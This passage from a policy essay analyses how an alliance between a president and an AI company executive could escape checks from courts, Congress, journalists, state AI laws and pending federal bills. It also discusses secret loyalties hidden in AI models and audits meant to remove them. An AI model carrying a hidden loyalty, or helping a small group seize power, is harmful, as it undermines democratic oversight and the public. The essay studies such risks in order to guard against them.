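The practical argument therefore holds for several of the safeguards Forethought relies on most. Recording alliances as a route is still most accurate, because it covers pairs that a short list would miss. But a ranking meant to guide policy should also show a separate total for executives and political leaders acting together. Otherwise a government might tighten contracts and audits, record a large fall in the danger from executives, and barely reduce the danger from joint cases.

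### Courts, legislators, journalists and states

Courts can act without the consent of either partner, but only if someone sues. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, but an allied company would not. Competitors, unions, states or private citizens would have to bring the case instead, as some of them did against DOGE, and they may lack both inside information and the legal right to sue. Courts are also slow, as the DOGE cases showed.

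Legislators can question executives in public, demand documents and withhold money without waiting for a plaintiff. Hashim and colleagues reported that members of Congress criticised Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a series of hearings in early December 2026. Huang had signed Trump's accord two months earlier, but good relations with the president did not spare him. The legislature is a weaker check when the president's party controls it and depends on the same donors.

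Journalists depend largely on people inside government and companies who are willing to talk. An alliance may produce more such sources, since it involves two organisations whose staff do not entirely trust each other. If AI replaced many of those staff, fewer people would be able to leak.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover only part of the problem. The criminal law that applied to Musk at DOGE exempts the president, and the Justice Department that enforces it works for him. The rules also deal with money, so if a president gives authority to an AI executive and gets obedient AI in return, both may gain a great deal of power without breaking the rules.

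State laws have an advantage here, because governors and state attorneys general do not work for the president. Since January 2026, California has required frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From January 1, 2027, a New York law will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which would give auditors a duty that the White House could not simply cancel.

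The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. More importantly, these laws regulate developers. They might expose a dangerous model, but a state cannot tell the president how to command the armed forces.

Congress can also override state laws. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have suspended some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the clause targeted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would therefore have weakened the state rules most relevant to advanced AI.

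### The bills before Congress

Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026 but none had reached the House floor. On November 19, three House members published an outline for broader legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They followed it with a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act.

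That made three serious proposals by December 4, none of which had become law. The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

This would check a company that hid a dangerous model from the government. It would do much less to check a company working with the president, because the Commerce Department is part of the executive branch. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A president could use that power to approve an ally's models quickly and delay its competitors'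 models, which would give him another favour to trade. But a formal process would at least give competitors a decision they could challenge in court.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but the evaluators would presumably answer to the executive branch too. It would also make developers liable for harm to others caused by their models' unintended actions. Liability is a more independent check, because an injured person can sue without the president's permission. But it would not obviously apply to the main danger of an alliance, which is AI that does what its owners intend. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

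None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Months earlier, Trahan had worked on the June draft with its three-year suspension. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with her in July, its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Leaving state laws in place may protect against an alliance as much as anything the bills would add, but this shift happened quickly and could be reversed just as quickly.

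Companies are also trying to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, so a company can try to weaken a check on itself without being allied with the president. If a president wanted the same weak bill, his party's votes could help pass it.

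### Measures that only shift the risk

Hadshar warned Qureshi in December 2025 that some measures may make one actor less likely to seize power and another more likely, without lowering the overall risk. For example, government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company but give officials more power to abuse.

She gave audits for secret loyalties as another example. A well-intentioned company might hide a loyalty in its models so that it could disable them if a government used them to seize power. An audit that removed the loyalty would also remove this defence. The example is uncomfortable because the public would have to trust the company with the kind of secret control that the audits are meant to prevent.

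An alliance between a political leader and an AI executive adds to the problem. Shifting power between the company and the government does some good when the two restrain each other, but little when they work together. A new law that gives the government more power also gives the leader more to offer the executive, and the reverse is true if the law favors the company.

Wiblin raised a broader objection with Davidson, that if AI will obey whoever controls it, blocking one group may leave the opportunity for the next. Davidson was more optimistic and thought the protection could sustain itself if every powerful AI refused to help a small group seize power and refused to build more obedient AI for it. Developers could also require wider human approval for more extreme actions. Those approvals would guard against an alliance only if they came from people well outside the executive's company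 and the leader's staff.

Hadshar prefers measures that help against several kinds of power concentration at once. She told 80,000 Hours that she would like legislatures and courts, not just the executive branch, to have excellent AI systems. She would also give investigative journalists the best models. And she supports training government AI to follow the law whatever its users order, which Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed.

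These measures depend on who supplies the AI. If Congress, the courts and the press all used models from the company in the alliance, they would be investigating the partners with a tool one partner had built. They would need at least one good supplier outside the alliance and a budget the president could not cut off.
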